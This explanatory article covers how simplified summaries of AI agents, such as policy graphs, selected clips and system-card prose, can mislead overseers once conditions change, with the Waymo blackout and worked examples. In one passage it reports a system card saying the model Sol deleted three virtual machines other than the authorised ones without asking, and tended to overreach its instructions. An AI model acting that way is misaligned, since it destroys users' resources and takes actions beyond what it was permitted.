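# When Simplified Abstractions of an AI Agent Mislead Overseers in Novel Situations

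## Abstractions of an agent and what overseers use them for

People who supervise an AI system usually work from a simplified account of it, such as a diagram of its habits, a short list of rules, or a few sentences about what it tends to do. This account is an abstraction, meaning that it treats many different situations as one. An abstraction can predict a system well in the conditions its examples came from and badly elsewhere, and its reader may get no warning when conditions change. Most research on the problem comes from explainable reinforcement learning, a field that tries to help people understand the behaviour of agents that learn by trial and error.

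### A dark traffic light in San Francisco

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and put out the traffic lights there. Waymo, the Alphabet subsidiary that runs driverless taxis in the city, later gave reporters a one-sentence account of what its cars do at a dark light: they treat it as a four-way stop. Fortune's *What happened when Waymo robotaxis met a San Francisco blackout* (2025) includes the statement.

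The one-sentence account was a good guide for much of the day. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the company's cars successfully crossed more than 7,000 dark signals. It also mentions that at some dark signals a car requests a confirmation check and waits for the answer, a step the one-sentence account leaves out. Waymo had found this effective in smaller outages, but in this one the requests came in faster than staff could answer them, and cars stood still at junctions.

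The Voice of San Francisco reported from a city hearing the following March that Waymo had about 70 remote assistants and that the company's data showed 1,593 stoppages in the affected area. Just over 800 cars had entered the outage zone, so some stopped more than once. There was roughly one stoppage for every four or five successful crossings, though some cars may have stopped away from the lights. City emergency staff called Waymo's hotline 31 times, and one caller spent 53 minutes on hold. According to the county transportation authority, SFCTA, at least three of the cars obstructed emergency services, and an ambulance was delayed by 40 minutes.

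An emergency planner with only the one-sentence account would have expected slow, orderly traffic at junctions. The account leaves out the length of the queue at Waymo's remote desk. In a small outage this omission did not matter, because the queue stayed short.

### Agents, policies and summaries

An agent is a system that repeatedly observes a situation and chooses an action. Each situation is called a state, and researchers often write it as a list of features, such as whether a light is lit and whether a junction is blocked. The agent's policy is its rule for picking an action in each state. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) gives the usual notation, which is π(s) = a for a policy that always picks action a in state s, and π(a|s) for one that gives each action a probability. In many agents the policy is a neural network, a function with so many numerical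 settings that a person can learn almost nothing by reading them.

An overseer is a person who must predict, approve or correct what an agent does. In principle, an overseer could read a policy as a table with one row per state, but the table quickly becomes too long to read. Twenty yes-or-no features give 2²⁰ states, a little over a million, which would take twelve days to read at one row a second without sleeping. Thirty features give more than a billion.

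An abstraction shortens the table by grouping rows. *Generation of Policy-Level Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (Topin and Veloso, 2019) defines a mapping l(s) that assigns each concrete state s to an abstract state, a group of states in which the agent behaves similarly. The paper then draws a graph whose nodes are the abstract states and whose edges are actions, each with the probability that it leads from one group to another. When chance affects an action's outcome, that probability is an average over the group and may be wrong for any particular state in it.

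A summary is an abstraction of a whole policy, made for people to read. It can be a graph, a decision tree, a set of rules, a short program or a selection of examples of the agent at work, and Saulières's review of more than 250 papers includes examples of each. *Toward Policy Explanations for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) treats an abstraction with hundreds of states and transitions as too complex for people, so its method reduces the abstraction to the most probable sequence of behaviour. The result is readable but necessarily omits whatever the agent does on less probable paths.

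From a summary, the overseer forms a mental model, a belief about how the system works that the overseer uses to predict it. The mental model is separate from the summary, so either can be right while the other is wrong.

Fidelity measures how well a summary matches the agent. Milani, Topin and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, an earlier survey with the same main title, define it as how faithful an explanation is to the model's true prediction. For a summary of a policy, the natural measure is a proportion. Let g(s) be the action that the summary predicts in state s, and let D be a set of situations. Then:

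fidelity on D = the share of situations s in D for which g(s) = π(s)

A summary's fidelity depends on D, the situations over which it is measured. Known conditions are the situations the summary was made from, and a novel situation is one that is absent from or very rare among them. High fidelity in known conditions does not guarantee high fidelity in novel ones. Measuring fidelity over both together doesn't solve this, because if one situation in a thousand is novel and the summary is wrong in every novel one, its overall fidelity can still be 99.9%.

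### Four uses of a summary

Overseers use summaries of an agent to predict its next action, judge what goal it pursues, decide when to trust it, and find its faults. All four uses involve extrapolating, to different degrees, beyond the situations in the summary.

Even prediction, which looks like the safest use of an abstraction, depends on how the abstraction groups states. Topin and Veloso offer their graphs as a way to forecast an agent's future path and give its probability. In any large environment, though, the agent will seldom return to exactly a recorded state, so the forecast must draw on other states in the same group. If the present state differs from the recorded ones in a feature that the grouping ignores, the forecast is reliable only if the agent's behaviour does not depend on that feature. At an unlit traffic light in San Francisco, the ignored feature was the queue for remote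 checks.

Overseers can also use an abstraction to judge an agent's goal. *Intention-aware policy graphs* (2024) uses policy graphs to answer questions about what an agent does, how and why. An answer to "why" creates expectations about how the agent will behave in situations nobody has recorded. Suppose an agent moves on a grid where the target square is always in the bottom right corner. "It heads for the target" and "it heads for the corner" fit every recorded move equally well. The two explanations predict different behavior only when someone moves the target, which is also when an overseer would most want to know which is true.

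Researchers most readily cite trust as the reason for summarizing an agent. Topin and Veloso write that a human operator without some view of the outcome of the agent's actions "must blindly trust" the agent's own evaluation. Milani and colleagues likewise tie understanding an agent to knowing when to intervene. But an overseer has little need for a summary where the agent has a long record of doing well, because that record is reason enough to leave it alone. Deciding whether to intervene is harder in situations at the edge of that record or beyond it.

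Recorded behaviour helps overseers most directly when they are looking for faults. For example, a graph can show an agent going round in a loop, which an overseer can recognise as a fault without extrapolating. *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization* (2019) aims for summaries that highlight an agent's weaknesses as well as its strengths. It also describes a harder class of fault, the "blind spot", where an agent acts wrongly because it cannot distinguish two states that differ in some important way. A summary that uses only the agent's own features will also merge those states, so the overseer will have the same blind spot. Nor can a summary of recorded runs include faults that never occurred in them.

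### Three ways a prediction goes wrong

When an overseer's prediction fails, the summary may be inaccurate or outdated, or the overseer may have inferred too much from it. People often confuse these errors, although the remedies differ.

An inaccurate summary wrongly predicts what the current agent will do. Many summaries are surrogates, simpler models that imitate the original policy from examples of its behaviour. Milani and colleagues observe that such a surrogate is based only on the states and actions in those examples, so it "may not be robust to novel situations". They add that even a high-fidelity surrogate only approximates the policy. Overseers who can run the agent can check a summary by putting the agent in the state in question and comparing its action with the summary's prediction. If the two differ, the summary needs to be improved.

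Over-reading happens when an overseer draws a conclusion that a correct summary does not support. Milani and colleagues give the example of users who infer causes from an explanation that provides only correlations. A graph might correctly show that a car brakes at dark traffic lights. The car brakes for the cross traffic that builds up at such junctions, but an overseer concludes that the dark light itself makes it brake, and so expects it to brake at one on an empty street. Refitting the graph to the same behaviour would not correct this mistake. The overseer needs to understand the summary's scope, which is the set of questions and situations for which it supports an answer.

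An outdated summary was once accurate, but the agent has since changed. After the blackout, Waymo began updating its whole fleet with more information about regional outages so that the cars would cross dark junctions "more decisively". A planner who learned in December that the cars stop and wait may now be wrong, and studying the December recordings more carefully would only confirm the outdated belief.

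Whether a summary is inaccurate or over-read can depend on its wording. Waymo said its cars are "designed to" handle dark signals as four-way stops. If that means every car proceeds in its turn at every dark signal, the summary is inaccurate. If it describes a default with exceptions, the summary is true, and anyone who expected traffic to keep moving over-read it. Readers cannot tell from the sentence alone which was meant, and the same is true of any summary whose maker has not stated its scope.

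### The agents in the experiments and the agents in use

Most experiments on how people understand agents use small reinforcement learning agents in games and grid worlds. *Can you see how I learn?* (2025), a study of what observers infer about an agent's learning, is typical in scale. Participants watched six short videos of a "robot" learning across two tasks, one on an eight-by-eight grid and the other involving a more complex agent with continuous actions. If only position matters, a policy for the grid fits on one page as 64 arrows. This small size helps the experimenter, who can look up what the agent would do on any square and check a participant's prediction against it.

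Most agents in wide use in 2026 are built on language models, and they write code, run commands and operate other software. The state of such an agent includes a whole conversation and the files and tools around it, and no one has a short list of features that describes that state. Developers often describe these agents in prose instead.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card*, published in July 2026 to report the risks of a new family of models, is a good example. Its introduction summarises in one sentence that the models show a greater tendency than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what the user intended, "though absolute rates remain low". The alignment chapter gives more detail about the largest model, Sol. OpenAI attributes its misbehaviour in coding work to eagerness to finish the task and to reading instructions permissively, so that anything the user has not explicitly and unambiguously prohibited counts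 as allowed. In one incident, a user authorised Sol to delete three virtual machines. Sol could not find them, so it picked three others without asking and ran the clean-up on those. OpenAI advises users to supervise the agent's work, particularly over long runs.

Those few paragraphs serve all four uses, giving a tendency to predict from, something close to a motive, advice on when to watch, and a list of faults. They are known to hold under narrower conditions than a casual reader might suppose. OpenAI took the openings of internal coding sessions, had the new model continue them with simulated tools, and used an automated monitor to grade the misbehaviour. When a grader had to pick the real session from a pair, it chose the simulated one 42% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The simulation was therefore fairly realistic, but only of work at OpenAI. OpenAI warns that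 the results do not directly measure safety outside the company, because conditions there differ. Members of the public who read the card to decide how closely to watch the agent are using it under those different conditions.

There is also no mapping l(s) for a paragraph. The overseer has to judge whether a given request is one on which the agent will be "overly persistent", as OpenAI puts it, and so does part of the abstracting. To compute the fidelity of such prose, someone must first turn it into definite predictions, and two careful people might produce different ones. This is a reason for caution in applying results from grid worlds to system cards. The experiments may well reveal habits that people bring to any simplified account, but they measured error rates only for readers of a small graph.

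Written descriptions of these agents also go out of date quickly. Eight weeks after the GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) described a successor, GPT-6 Astra, as better at staying within its authorised scope. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra drew roughly half as many flags for higher-severity misbehaviour as Sol. An overseer still relying on the July description would now expect too much overreach. But the September description does not guarantee that Astra will stay within scope. Within a week, OpenAI had added a caution to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

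Smaller changes can mislead too. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5* warns that the agent occasionally takes actions nobody requested, such as drafting an email. *Prompting Claude Fable 5.1* reports that the next version writes fewer progress updates during long tasks, so it goes quiet for minutes at a time. Someone used to the older agent's regular updates could easily mistake the silence for a breakdown. *Prompting best practices*, Anthropic's general guide for developers, advises treating any technique that names a model "as measured on that model" and testing it before applying it to another.

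## How a summary is built from recorded behaviour

A policy graph comes from a fixed procedure, unlike a paragraph in a system card, so anyone can trace a number in it back to the recorded steps and see where information was lost. Topin and Veloso's graphs are a good place to start because later methods borrow from them and the arithmetic can be done by hand.

### Sorting recorded steps into groups

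Topin and Veloso build their summary, called an Abstract Policy Graph, from a finished policy, a collection of recorded steps and a value function. Each recorded step consists of the state the agent was in, the action it took and the state it reached. The value function V(s) estimates the total reward the agent will collect from state s onwards, and many learning methods produce one along with the policy. In Topin and Veloso's test tasks, the agent loses one point per step until it finishes the task. If one state's value is 6 lower than another's, the agent is therefore estimated to need six more steps to finish from that state.

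The recorded steps may date from training, when the agent still behaved differently. The algorithm therefore discards every step whose action the finished policy would not take in that state. It then sorts the rest by action, putting all the "drive forward" steps in one group and all the "turn left" steps in another.

These groups are still far too coarse. Ideally a group would hold only interchangeable states, from which the agent would act alike now and at every later step. Checking this directly means working out the future from every state, which is often too expensive. Topin and Veloso use value as a stand-in, on the reasoning that two states with similar values probably lead to similar futures. They then look for features that make a difference to value within a group. For a yes-or-no feature, the importance is:

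I = (q0 − q1) × √(p0 × p1)

Here p0 is the share of the group's states where the answer is "no", and p1 is the share where it is "yes", so the two add up to 1. The average values of the "no" and "yes" states are q0 and q1. The bracket therefore measures how much the feature matters to value, and its sign gives the direction. The square root measures how evenly the feature divides the group. It equals one half when the two answers are equally common and shrinks towards zero as one of them becomes rare.

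The importance is a product whose absolute value equals the standard deviation across the group when we replace each state's value with the average for its answer, either q0 or q1.

The algorithm finds the feature with the largest absolute importance in any group and splits that group in two on that feature. It recalculates the importances in the two new groups and repeats until no feature in any group has an absolute importance above a chosen threshold. It always stops, because after a split on a feature, that feature has only one answer in each half, so its importance there is zero.

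### A warehouse robot

A hypothetical robot drove forward on 1,000 recorded steps. Two features describe each state: whether the robot is carrying a parcel and whether the door ahead is closed.

| | Door open | Door closed |
|---|---|---|
| Carrying a parcel | 495 steps, value 16 | 5 steps, value 6 |
| Not carrying | 495 steps, value 10 | 5 steps, value 0 |

The robot carries a parcel in half of the steps, and the average value differs by 6 between carrying and not carrying, so the importance of carrying is 6 × √(0.5 × 0.5) = 3. The difference in average value is larger for the door, at 10, but the door is closed in only 10 of 1,000 steps, so its importance is 10 × √(0.99 × 0.01), or about 0.995.

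With a threshold of 1, the algorithm splits the group by whether the agent is carrying a parcel. In each half the door is closed in five steps out of 500, which is still 1%, and the gap is still 10. The door's importance is therefore 0.995 again, just under the threshold, so the algorithm stops. The graph has one abstract state for driving forward with a parcel and one for driving forward without, and neither records whether the door is open.

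Changing one feature can change the value by more than the threshold, even when no importance exceeds it. Topin and Veloso read the threshold as a kind of guarantee that such changes should not be expected, and set it to the smallest difference in value between the best and second-best action, which in their tasks is one step. In the robot example, however, closing the door changes the value by 10 while the threshold is 1. This can happen because the formula multiplies the gap in value by a number that is never more than one half and is tiny for a rare feature. A feature present in a share p of the group causes a split only if its gap exceeds the threshold divided by √(p × (1 − p)). With a threshold of 1, the gap must exceed 2 for a feature present half the time, about 10 for one present in 1% of steps, and about 100 for one present in a single step out of 10,000.

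The outcome can also depend on a single recorded step. If the robot had met a closed door in six of the 500 carrying steps instead of five, the door's importance there would have been about 1.09, and the algorithm would have split the carrying group again. Lowering the threshold to 0.5 would make the algorithm split both halves again, but the graph would be larger, and each new closed-door state would be based on five observations.

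The algorithm can also miss features that matter only in combination. Suppose the robot saves time when its parcel and lane are the same colour and loses time when they differ, and that all four combinations of red and blue are equally common. The average value is then the same for red and blue parcels, and the same for red and blue lanes. Both features have an importance of zero, so the algorithm never splits on either. Topin and Veloso attribute the errors in their own experiments to the order of splitting, because the algorithm always splits on the feature with the largest importance first and never looks ahead.

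### Counting the edges

Once the groups are final, the algorithm writes a lookup table that assigns each recorded starting state to its group. It then goes through the steps again and counts where they lead. If a group contains 500 steps, each step adds 1/500 to the edge from that group to the group where the step ended. Steps that finish the task lead to a special end state.

Suppose the robot reached the dock on all 495 carrying steps with an open door and on none of the five with a closed door. The edge from the carrying group to the dock then has a probability of 495/500, or 99%. This is correct for a carrying step drawn at random from the record, although the chance was 100% when the door was open and zero when it was closed.

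Topin and Veloso state that their edge probabilities hold only for one action taken from the recorded states. Forecasting several steps ahead also requires assuming that the next group depends only on the present group, not on how the agent got there. They tested such forecasts in an invented production task, in which an agent must make items that require other items. The task had 15 items and so 32,768 possible states, and the algorithm received half of the states in which the agent still had work to do. When each action had a fixed outcome, the graphs predicted the agent's later actions correctly every time. When chance affected the outcomes, accuracy declined gradually with the number of steps ahead.

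They also tested whether graphs made from part of the record could identify which features matter in a given state. The graphs classified features correctly more than 93% of the time with only 10% of the states, and 98.7% of the time with 80%. These are good results, but the gaps were easy to fill. The agent's starting points were spread evenly over all unfinished states, so the missing states differed from the recorded ones mostly by chance. In a warehouse, the record may lack a closed door because it covers only the day shift, when nobody closes it, and then it also lacks everything else specific to the night shift.

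The method produces small graphs. Topin and Veloso ran it on tasks with 32 to just over a billion states. Each extra item doubled the number of states, but the number of groups grew more slowly than the number of items.

Later researchers kept the counting but grouped states differently. Liu, McCalmon and colleagues (2023), in *A novel policy-graph approach with natural language and counterfactual abstractions*, start from fewer than 500 recorded steps. They scatter artificial data points evenly among the real ones and train a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no tests, to tell them apart. The regions where real points are dense become the abstract states. A taller tree gives more regions, so the program sets the height to minimise the sum of the error in predicted value, the average uncertainty about the agent's action within a region, and a penalty for each extra node.

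Liu and colleagues also label the nodes in words, using statements that a user supplies. A node's label includes a statement if it is true of more than a set share of the node's states. An older method by Hayes and Shah required the statement to be true of all of them, and in a pole-balancing task it sometimes produced no label. The looser rule always produces a label, but the label can be false for some of the node's states. With a cut-off of 90%, the label for the robot's carrying group would include "the door is open", even though the door was closed in five of the steps.

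### Graphs built on predicates that people choose

In *Intention-aware policy graphs*, Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues have people, rather than a formula, choose the predicates, the yes-or-no statements that describe a state. Someone who knows the warehouse can therefore include a predicate about the door. A program checks every predicate against every recorded state, and each distinct pattern of answers becomes an abstract state. The program then counts how often each action followed each pattern and which pattern came next. The method needs no value function or access to the agent's network, so it works even when one can only watch the agent.

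Each added predicate lets the graph express more, but it also spreads the same recordings over more patterns. Five predicates allow 32 patterns, so the robot's 1,000 steps would average about 31 observations per pattern. Ten predicates allow 1,024 patterns, which leaves an average of less than one observation each. If the list includes both "carrying" and "door closed", the graph will show, based on five steps, that the robot never reached the dock in that condition. Even if the true chance of getting through were 45%, five failures in a row would happen about one time in twenty. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues add that the critical states, where people most want an explanation, are often rare, so the need for recordings grows fastest there.

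They measured the trade-off in Overcooked, a game in which two agents cook onion soup together in a small kitchen. They recorded 1,500 episodes of up to 400 steps each for their graphs, or at most 600,000 steps in total, and compared four sets of predicates. The smallest set describes what the agent is holding, the state of the pot, and the next move towards each of five items. The others add what the partner is holding, which direction the partner is in, or both. In a kitchen with one pot, the smallest set allows 155,520 combinations in principle and the largest allows about 6.2 million, though most of these cannot arise in play.

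To see how much of the behaviour a graph captured, they built a substitute agent that picks its actions using only the graph's probabilities. The table shows the results for one agent in a kitchen where it and its partner stand in separate areas and must pass things over a counter. The original agent and its partner averaged 108 points. Uncertainty is measured in bits, where 0 means certainty and 1 is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss.

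| Predicates describe | Uncertainty about the action | Uncertainty about what follows | Substitute's score compared with the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's own situation | 1.70 | 0.48 | −108 |
| Also what the partner holds | 1.57 | 0.68 | −108 |
| Also where the partner stands | 1.65 | 0.79 | +1 |
| Both | 1.49 | 0.91 | +9 |

A difference of −108 means that the substitute scored zero. Including the partner's position restored the whole score, while including what the partner held made no difference. Yet the graph that includes what the partner holds has lower uncertainty about both the action and what follows, so someone choosing between these two sets by uncertainty alone would have picked the one that didn't improve the score. Scores in this game vary a lot, and Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues call the overall relation between uncertainty and score inconclusive. In a simpler kitchen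 with the same type of agent, the substitute's loss shrank from 61 points to 7 as the predicates grew richer.

Average uncertainty is a poor guide partly because it weights each state by how often it occurs. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues illustrate this with an invented agent at a traffic light that is rewarded only for moving on green, which rarely shows. A graph that merges green with yellow has a lower average uncertainty than one that keeps green separate, but only the second contains the rule that earns the reward. The square root in Topin and Veloso's formula similarly discounts rare conditions.

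### Summaries made of selected examples

Another approach is to show examples of the agent's behaviour instead of describing its policy. Such summaries are common. Saulières lists 13 works that select sequences of behaviour and eight that select critical states, compared with nine that fit a graph to a finished policy, including two that turn a recurrent network into a finite-state machine. The main design decision is the rule for choosing the examples.

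Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, select by the importance of a state, which is a different quantity from the importance of a feature:

I(s) = highest Q(s, a) − lowest Q(s, a)

Q(s, a) is the agent's estimate of the total reward it will collect if it takes action a in state s and follows its policy afterwards. A state's importance is high when a wrong action there would lose a lot of reward. Missing a motorway exit can delay a driver by half an hour, so approaching the exit is an important state, whereas reaching a junction where both streets take equally long is not.

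The program runs the agent in simulation and calculates the importance of the state at every step. It keeps a short list of clips, each with an important state and the states around it for context. Once the list is full, a new clip replaces the one with the least important state, but only if the new clip's state is more important. Amir and Amir tested this on a version of Pac-Man. They ran 50 simulations and kept five clips of 40 states each, so a viewer saw 200 states in all. They required a gap of at least 50 states between clips to prevent overlap.

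The most important states may all look alike, in which case the five clips show much the same thing. A variant, HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, compares each new state with the most similar one already on the list and replaces that state's clip only if the new state is more important. A less important but unusual clip can therefore stay on the list. The original method is still a standard baseline, and *From Actions to Words* (2025), which develops prose summaries, uses it as one in its user study.

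The formula depends heavily on the worst action available, even if the agent would never take it. Suppose the robot is at a junction where going straight has a Q-value of 10, turning left has 9.9, and reversing down a staircase has −50. The importance is 60, although the only real decision is between two nearly equal routes. *I Don't Think So* (2021) instead uses the difference between the best and second-best actions, which here is 0.1. Milani and colleagues observe that HIGHLIGHTS-type importance measures tend to select extreme behaviour, in states where the agent risks doing very badly.

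Examples therefore treat rare conditions in almost the opposite way to a graph. If the robot's Q-values differ sharply at a closed door, closed doors could fill all five clips, and a viewer couldn't tell from the clips that they made up 1% of the record. But the Q-values are the agent's own estimates, so if the robot has never learned that closed doors matter, its Q-values there will be nearly equal and the clips will include no closed doors.

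Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018), in *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, show single states where the choice of action matters greatly. Under their first definition, a state is critical if the policy gives nearly all the probability to one action. Under the second, it is critical if the best action's Q-value exceeds the average over all actions by more than a threshold. They found the second definition more reliable in practice, because a policy trained to act as randomly as it can while still performing well may exploit quirks of the simulator to appear random.

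For a simulated car on a motorway, researchers recorded 10,000 steps and kept the 1,000 most critical states. They sorted these into ten clusters by how the network represented them internally, and showed people the most critical state from each cluster. A single picture therefore represents all the states in a cluster, even if a driver would consider them quite different.

Huang and colleagues suggest that a supervisor should take control when a situation seems critical to her but is not among the states that the policy treats as critical. This advice is sensible if she knows the policy's full list, but if she has seen only ten states out of 1,000, she cannot tell why none of them shows a red light. The policy may overlook red lights, the summary may have shown another state in their place, or the car may not have encountered one during the recording. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that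 the user must generalise correctly from the critical states shown to the others.

### What a summary returns for a state nobody recorded

What comes back for a state outside the record depends on how the summary was made.

| Summary | Result for an unrecorded state |
|---|---|
| Abstract Policy Graph, using the lookup table | Nothing |
| Abstract Policy Graph, using the features that define each group | An ordinary answer with no warning |
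| Graph made with a clustering tree | An ordinary answer with no warning |
| Predicate graph, if the pattern of answers is in the record | An ordinary answer with no warning |
| Predicate graph, if the pattern is new | Nothing, or the nearest known pattern |
| Rules in words | An ordinary answer with no warning |
| Selected examples | Nothing |

Abstract Policy Graphs have two entries because Topin and Veloso also describe each group by the features that the algorithm split on to create it. A new state fits a group if the agent would take the same action there and those features match. Suppose the robot comes to a wet ramp that is not in the record. If it drives forward with a parcel, the state fits the carrying group, and the graph gives the robot a 99% chance of reaching the dock.

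Topin and Veloso conclude that the agent is "oblivious" to the features outside a group's description. The record can support this conclusion for a feature that varied. But if every recorded door was open, then p1 is zero and so is the door's importance, no matter what the robot would do at a closed door. An importance of zero can mean that a feature makes no difference or that it never varied in the record, and the graph looks the same either way.

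A decision tree assigns any state, recorded or not, to one of its leaves. The clustering that Liu and colleagues use finds where the record is empty by distinguishing real points from artificial ones. That information could be useful to a reader, but their finished graphs show the populated regions and the routes between them.

When a predicate graph lacks observations of a state, Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues suggest using similar states instead, though this makes the graph somewhat less reliable. They measure similarity by counting the predicates on which two states differ, without weighting them, so whether a door is closed counts as much as the colour of the parcel. If the robot carries a blue parcel to a closed door for the first time, "blue parcel, open door" and "red parcel, closed door" are equally similar to this state, but they lead to opposite forecasts.

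Returning nothing for a state that is not in the graph can be more informative. In one Overcooked run, the agent was holding soup next to the serving area when it found an onion on the counter in front of it, a pattern that had not occurred in any recorded episode. The agent got stuck, alternating between reaching for the onion and turning away. At that point, the researchers' plot of its intentions fell below zero, which is how they marked a state missing from the graph. Anyone looking at the plot could therefore see that the graph did not cover the situation.

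Rules in words also apply to situations missing from the record. *Toward Policy Explanations for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, by Boggess, Kraus and Feng, describes a program that answers questions such as "When does the drone rescue the victim?" The program lists the recorded patterns in which the agents took the action and those in which they did not. It then looks for a minimal logical formula that covers every pattern on the first list and none on the second, and turns the formula into a sentence. The formula can cover a pattern on neither list if that makes the sentence shorter. For example, if every recorded door was open, "the robot drives forward when it carries a parcel" fits the record as well as "the robot drives forward when it carries a parcel and the door is open". The program would return the shorter version, which also covers closed doors.

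### Sound graphs with missing edges

Boggess, Kraus and Feng call their graphs "sound", meaning that every edge with a probability above zero corresponds to at least one decision the agents made while the program was recording. In their example, three robots carry out a search and rescue task, and six predicates record whether the robots have detected or completed each part of it. The resulting graph has 63 states and 577 transitions.

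Soundness guarantees that the agents did everything the graph shows, but the graph may leave out other things they could do. Six predicates for each of three robots allow 2¹⁸ patterns, or 262,144, and the graph contains 63 of them. Many of the missing patterns are impossible, such as a completed rescue on a map with no victim, but some may just not have come up during recording, and a reader can't tell from the graph which are which. A graph made from a single recorded step would also be sound, and it would give that step a probability of 100%.

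Recording for longer helps capture rare events, but only those that can occur during the recording. If an outcome follows one visit in 500, a record of 500 visits has about a 37% chance of missing it, and a record of 2,500 visits has less than a 1% chance. If an outcome occurs only when a door is closed, it won't appear in any number of visits recorded with the door open.

Soundness also applies to each edge separately. Boggess, Kraus and Feng summarise a graph by its most probable path, which they find by giving each edge a length equal to minus the logarithm of its probability and applying a standard shortest-path algorithm. They call this path sound too, because it comes from a sound graph. Each step on the path occurred, but the steps may never have occurred in that order within one run. Suppose one robot goes from the shelves into a corridor and on to the dock, while another goes from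 the loading bay into the same corridor and on to the charger. If the predicates do not distinguish the two robots in the corridor, the graph will contain a route from the shelves to the charger that no robot has taken.

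## Why a summary that fits known conditions can fail in new ones

By day, the warehouse robot's graph correctly shows a 99% chance that driving forward with a parcel leads to the dock. Suppose the warehouse adds a night shift whose staff keep the door closed half the time. The robot behaves as before, driving forward and getting through whenever the door is open. At night it reaches the dock on only 50% of these steps, while the graph still shows 99%.

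### A feature that rarely varied

The graph leaves out the door because staff seldom closed it by day, which kept its importance just under the threshold of 1. If staff had closed it half the time during the recording, its importance would have been 10 × √(0.5 × 0.5) = 5. The parcel scores only 3, so Topin and Veloso's algorithm would have split on the door first. Only the staff's habits would have changed, not the robot, the threshold or the gap in value, so an importance score depends on the building as well as on the robot.

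Checking the graph's fidelity, meaning the share of actions it predicts correctly, would not catch the error at night. The graph predicts that the robot will drive forward, and the robot does, so fidelity stays at 100%. But the graph's forecast of where that action leads is wrong. An overseer who wants to know whether parcels will arrive has to test the graph's edges as well as its nodes.

Leaving out rare conditions is still reasonable, because a graph with a node for everything that happens in 1% of steps would be too large to read, and by day the omission causes one wrong forecast in a hundred. The error at night depends on how much the frequencies change. If staff closed the door on 5% of night steps, the forecast would be off by only four percentage points. A new record made at that rate would give the door an importance of about 2.2, enough for a split. Even a modest recording at night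 would correct the graph, but someone has to suspect that conditions differ at night.

### How large the error can grow

In this case and others like it, the summary's error rate in new conditions is at most k × e + u, where e is its error rate in known conditions, k is the largest factor by which any recorded state has become more common, and u is the share of new situations that nobody recorded.

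To derive this, write P(s) for how often state s occurs in the known conditions and Q(s) for how often it occurs in the new ones. Let w(s) be 1 if the summary's prediction in state s is wrong and 0 if it is right. Then:

new error = (sum of Q(s) × w(s) over recorded states) + (sum of Q(s) × w(s) over unrecorded states)

≤ k × (sum of P(s) × w(s) over recorded states) + (sum of Q(s) over unrecorded states) = k × e + u

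The second line holds because Q(s) is at most k × P(s) for a recorded state, and w(s) is at most 1 for any state.

In the robot example, suppose the graph predicts that a carrying step ends at the dock. This is wrong 1% of the time by day, so e is 0.01. Doors are closed on 1% of steps by day and 50% at night, so k is 50. The record includes both open and closed doors, so u is zero. The bound is 50 × 0.01 = 0.5, which equals the graph's error at night.

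A perfect score on the record does not reduce u. If nobody had ever closed the door by day, the graph would have made no errors on its record, but half of the night's situations would then be new, so u would be 0.5 and the bound would again be 0.5.

The true error can be far lower than the bound. Suppose a better robot can open closed doors, and fails on 1% of daytime deliveries only because it drops parcels at open ones. Its e and k are the same as before, but there are fewer open doors at night, so its error falls to about 0.5%. An overseer who knows only the daytime error rate cannot tell the two robots apart. Knowing where the errors occurred helps, because errors clustered in a rare condition are likely to become more frequent if that condition becomes common.

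It is also easy to miscalculate k. The robot carries a parcel on half of its steps both by day and by night, so someone who compared how often each node of the graph occurs would find no difference. They would set k to 1 and conclude that the error could not exceed 1%. They would miss the change because it happened within a node, and the graph doesn't show changes there.

Counting concrete states avoids this mistake, but in a large environment hardly any concrete state occurs twice, so u is close to 1 and the bound is uninformative. Lowering u requires grouping the states in a way that keeps every feature that affects whether the prediction is right. But an overseer who had known those features could have included them in the summary.

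*Smaller Abstract State Spaces Enable Cross-Scale Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Mustakim and Lehnert, 2026) gives a theoretical bound on the reward lost by an agent that has learned to act almost optimally in the histories it has seen and acts arbitrarily in all others. The loss is at most a small amount weighted by the share of histories it has seen, plus the largest possible loss weighted by the share it has not.

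Their main theorem is about an agent that learns with an abstraction under one set of starting conditions and then acts under another. It splits the bound on lost reward into two parts:

- Abstraction error is the difference between the rewards and transitions of real states and those of the abstract state that stands for them.
- Shift error is the difference between an abstract state's rewards and transitions in training and the same quantities in the new conditions.

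The abstraction error and the shift error both weight each state by how often a policy visits it in the new conditions, so being rare in training doesn't reduce a state's weight. In the warehouse, "carrying a parcel" leads to the dock 99% of the time by day and 50% at night, and that gap is a shift error. Adding more abstract states can always reduce the abstraction error, but it may increase the shift error.

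The theorem concerns how well an agent performs when it uses an abstraction itself, so it doesn't directly estimate how badly a summary misleads a reader. For example, a robot whose network handles closed doors perfectly would lose no reward at night, but a graph that left out the door could still give the overseer a false picture of what the robot does at the door.

### Two accounts of one game

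The robot's graph contained a definite error that more data would have exposed. In other cases, two quite different descriptions fit all the data, and a longer recording under the same conditions would never distinguish between them. Some of the best evidence for this comes from attempts to describe agents with memory.

A recurrent policy is a neural network that carries a list of numbers from one step to the next as its memory. The numbers have no obvious meaning. In *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, Koul, Fern and Greydanus (2018) showed how to turn such a policy into a finite-state machine, a diagram with a limited number of memory states and one action attached to each. Each arrow between states shows the observation that triggers the move.

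Koul and colleagues first run the policy and collect its memory values and processed observations. They train two autoencoders, networks that compress an input into a short code and rebuild the input from that code. Each position in the code can hold only −1, 0 or 1, so there are finitely many codes. They insert the autoencoders into the policy so that memory and observations must pass through them, and retrain the policy if this makes it play worse. Then they run the policy again, make each distinct memory code a state of the machine, and record in a table each transition that occurred.

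The table has no entry for combinations of state and observation that never came up. A summary could mark these as unknown, but Koul and colleagues instead merged equivalent states. In Pong, this left a machine with three memory states and ten observations that still played perfectly.

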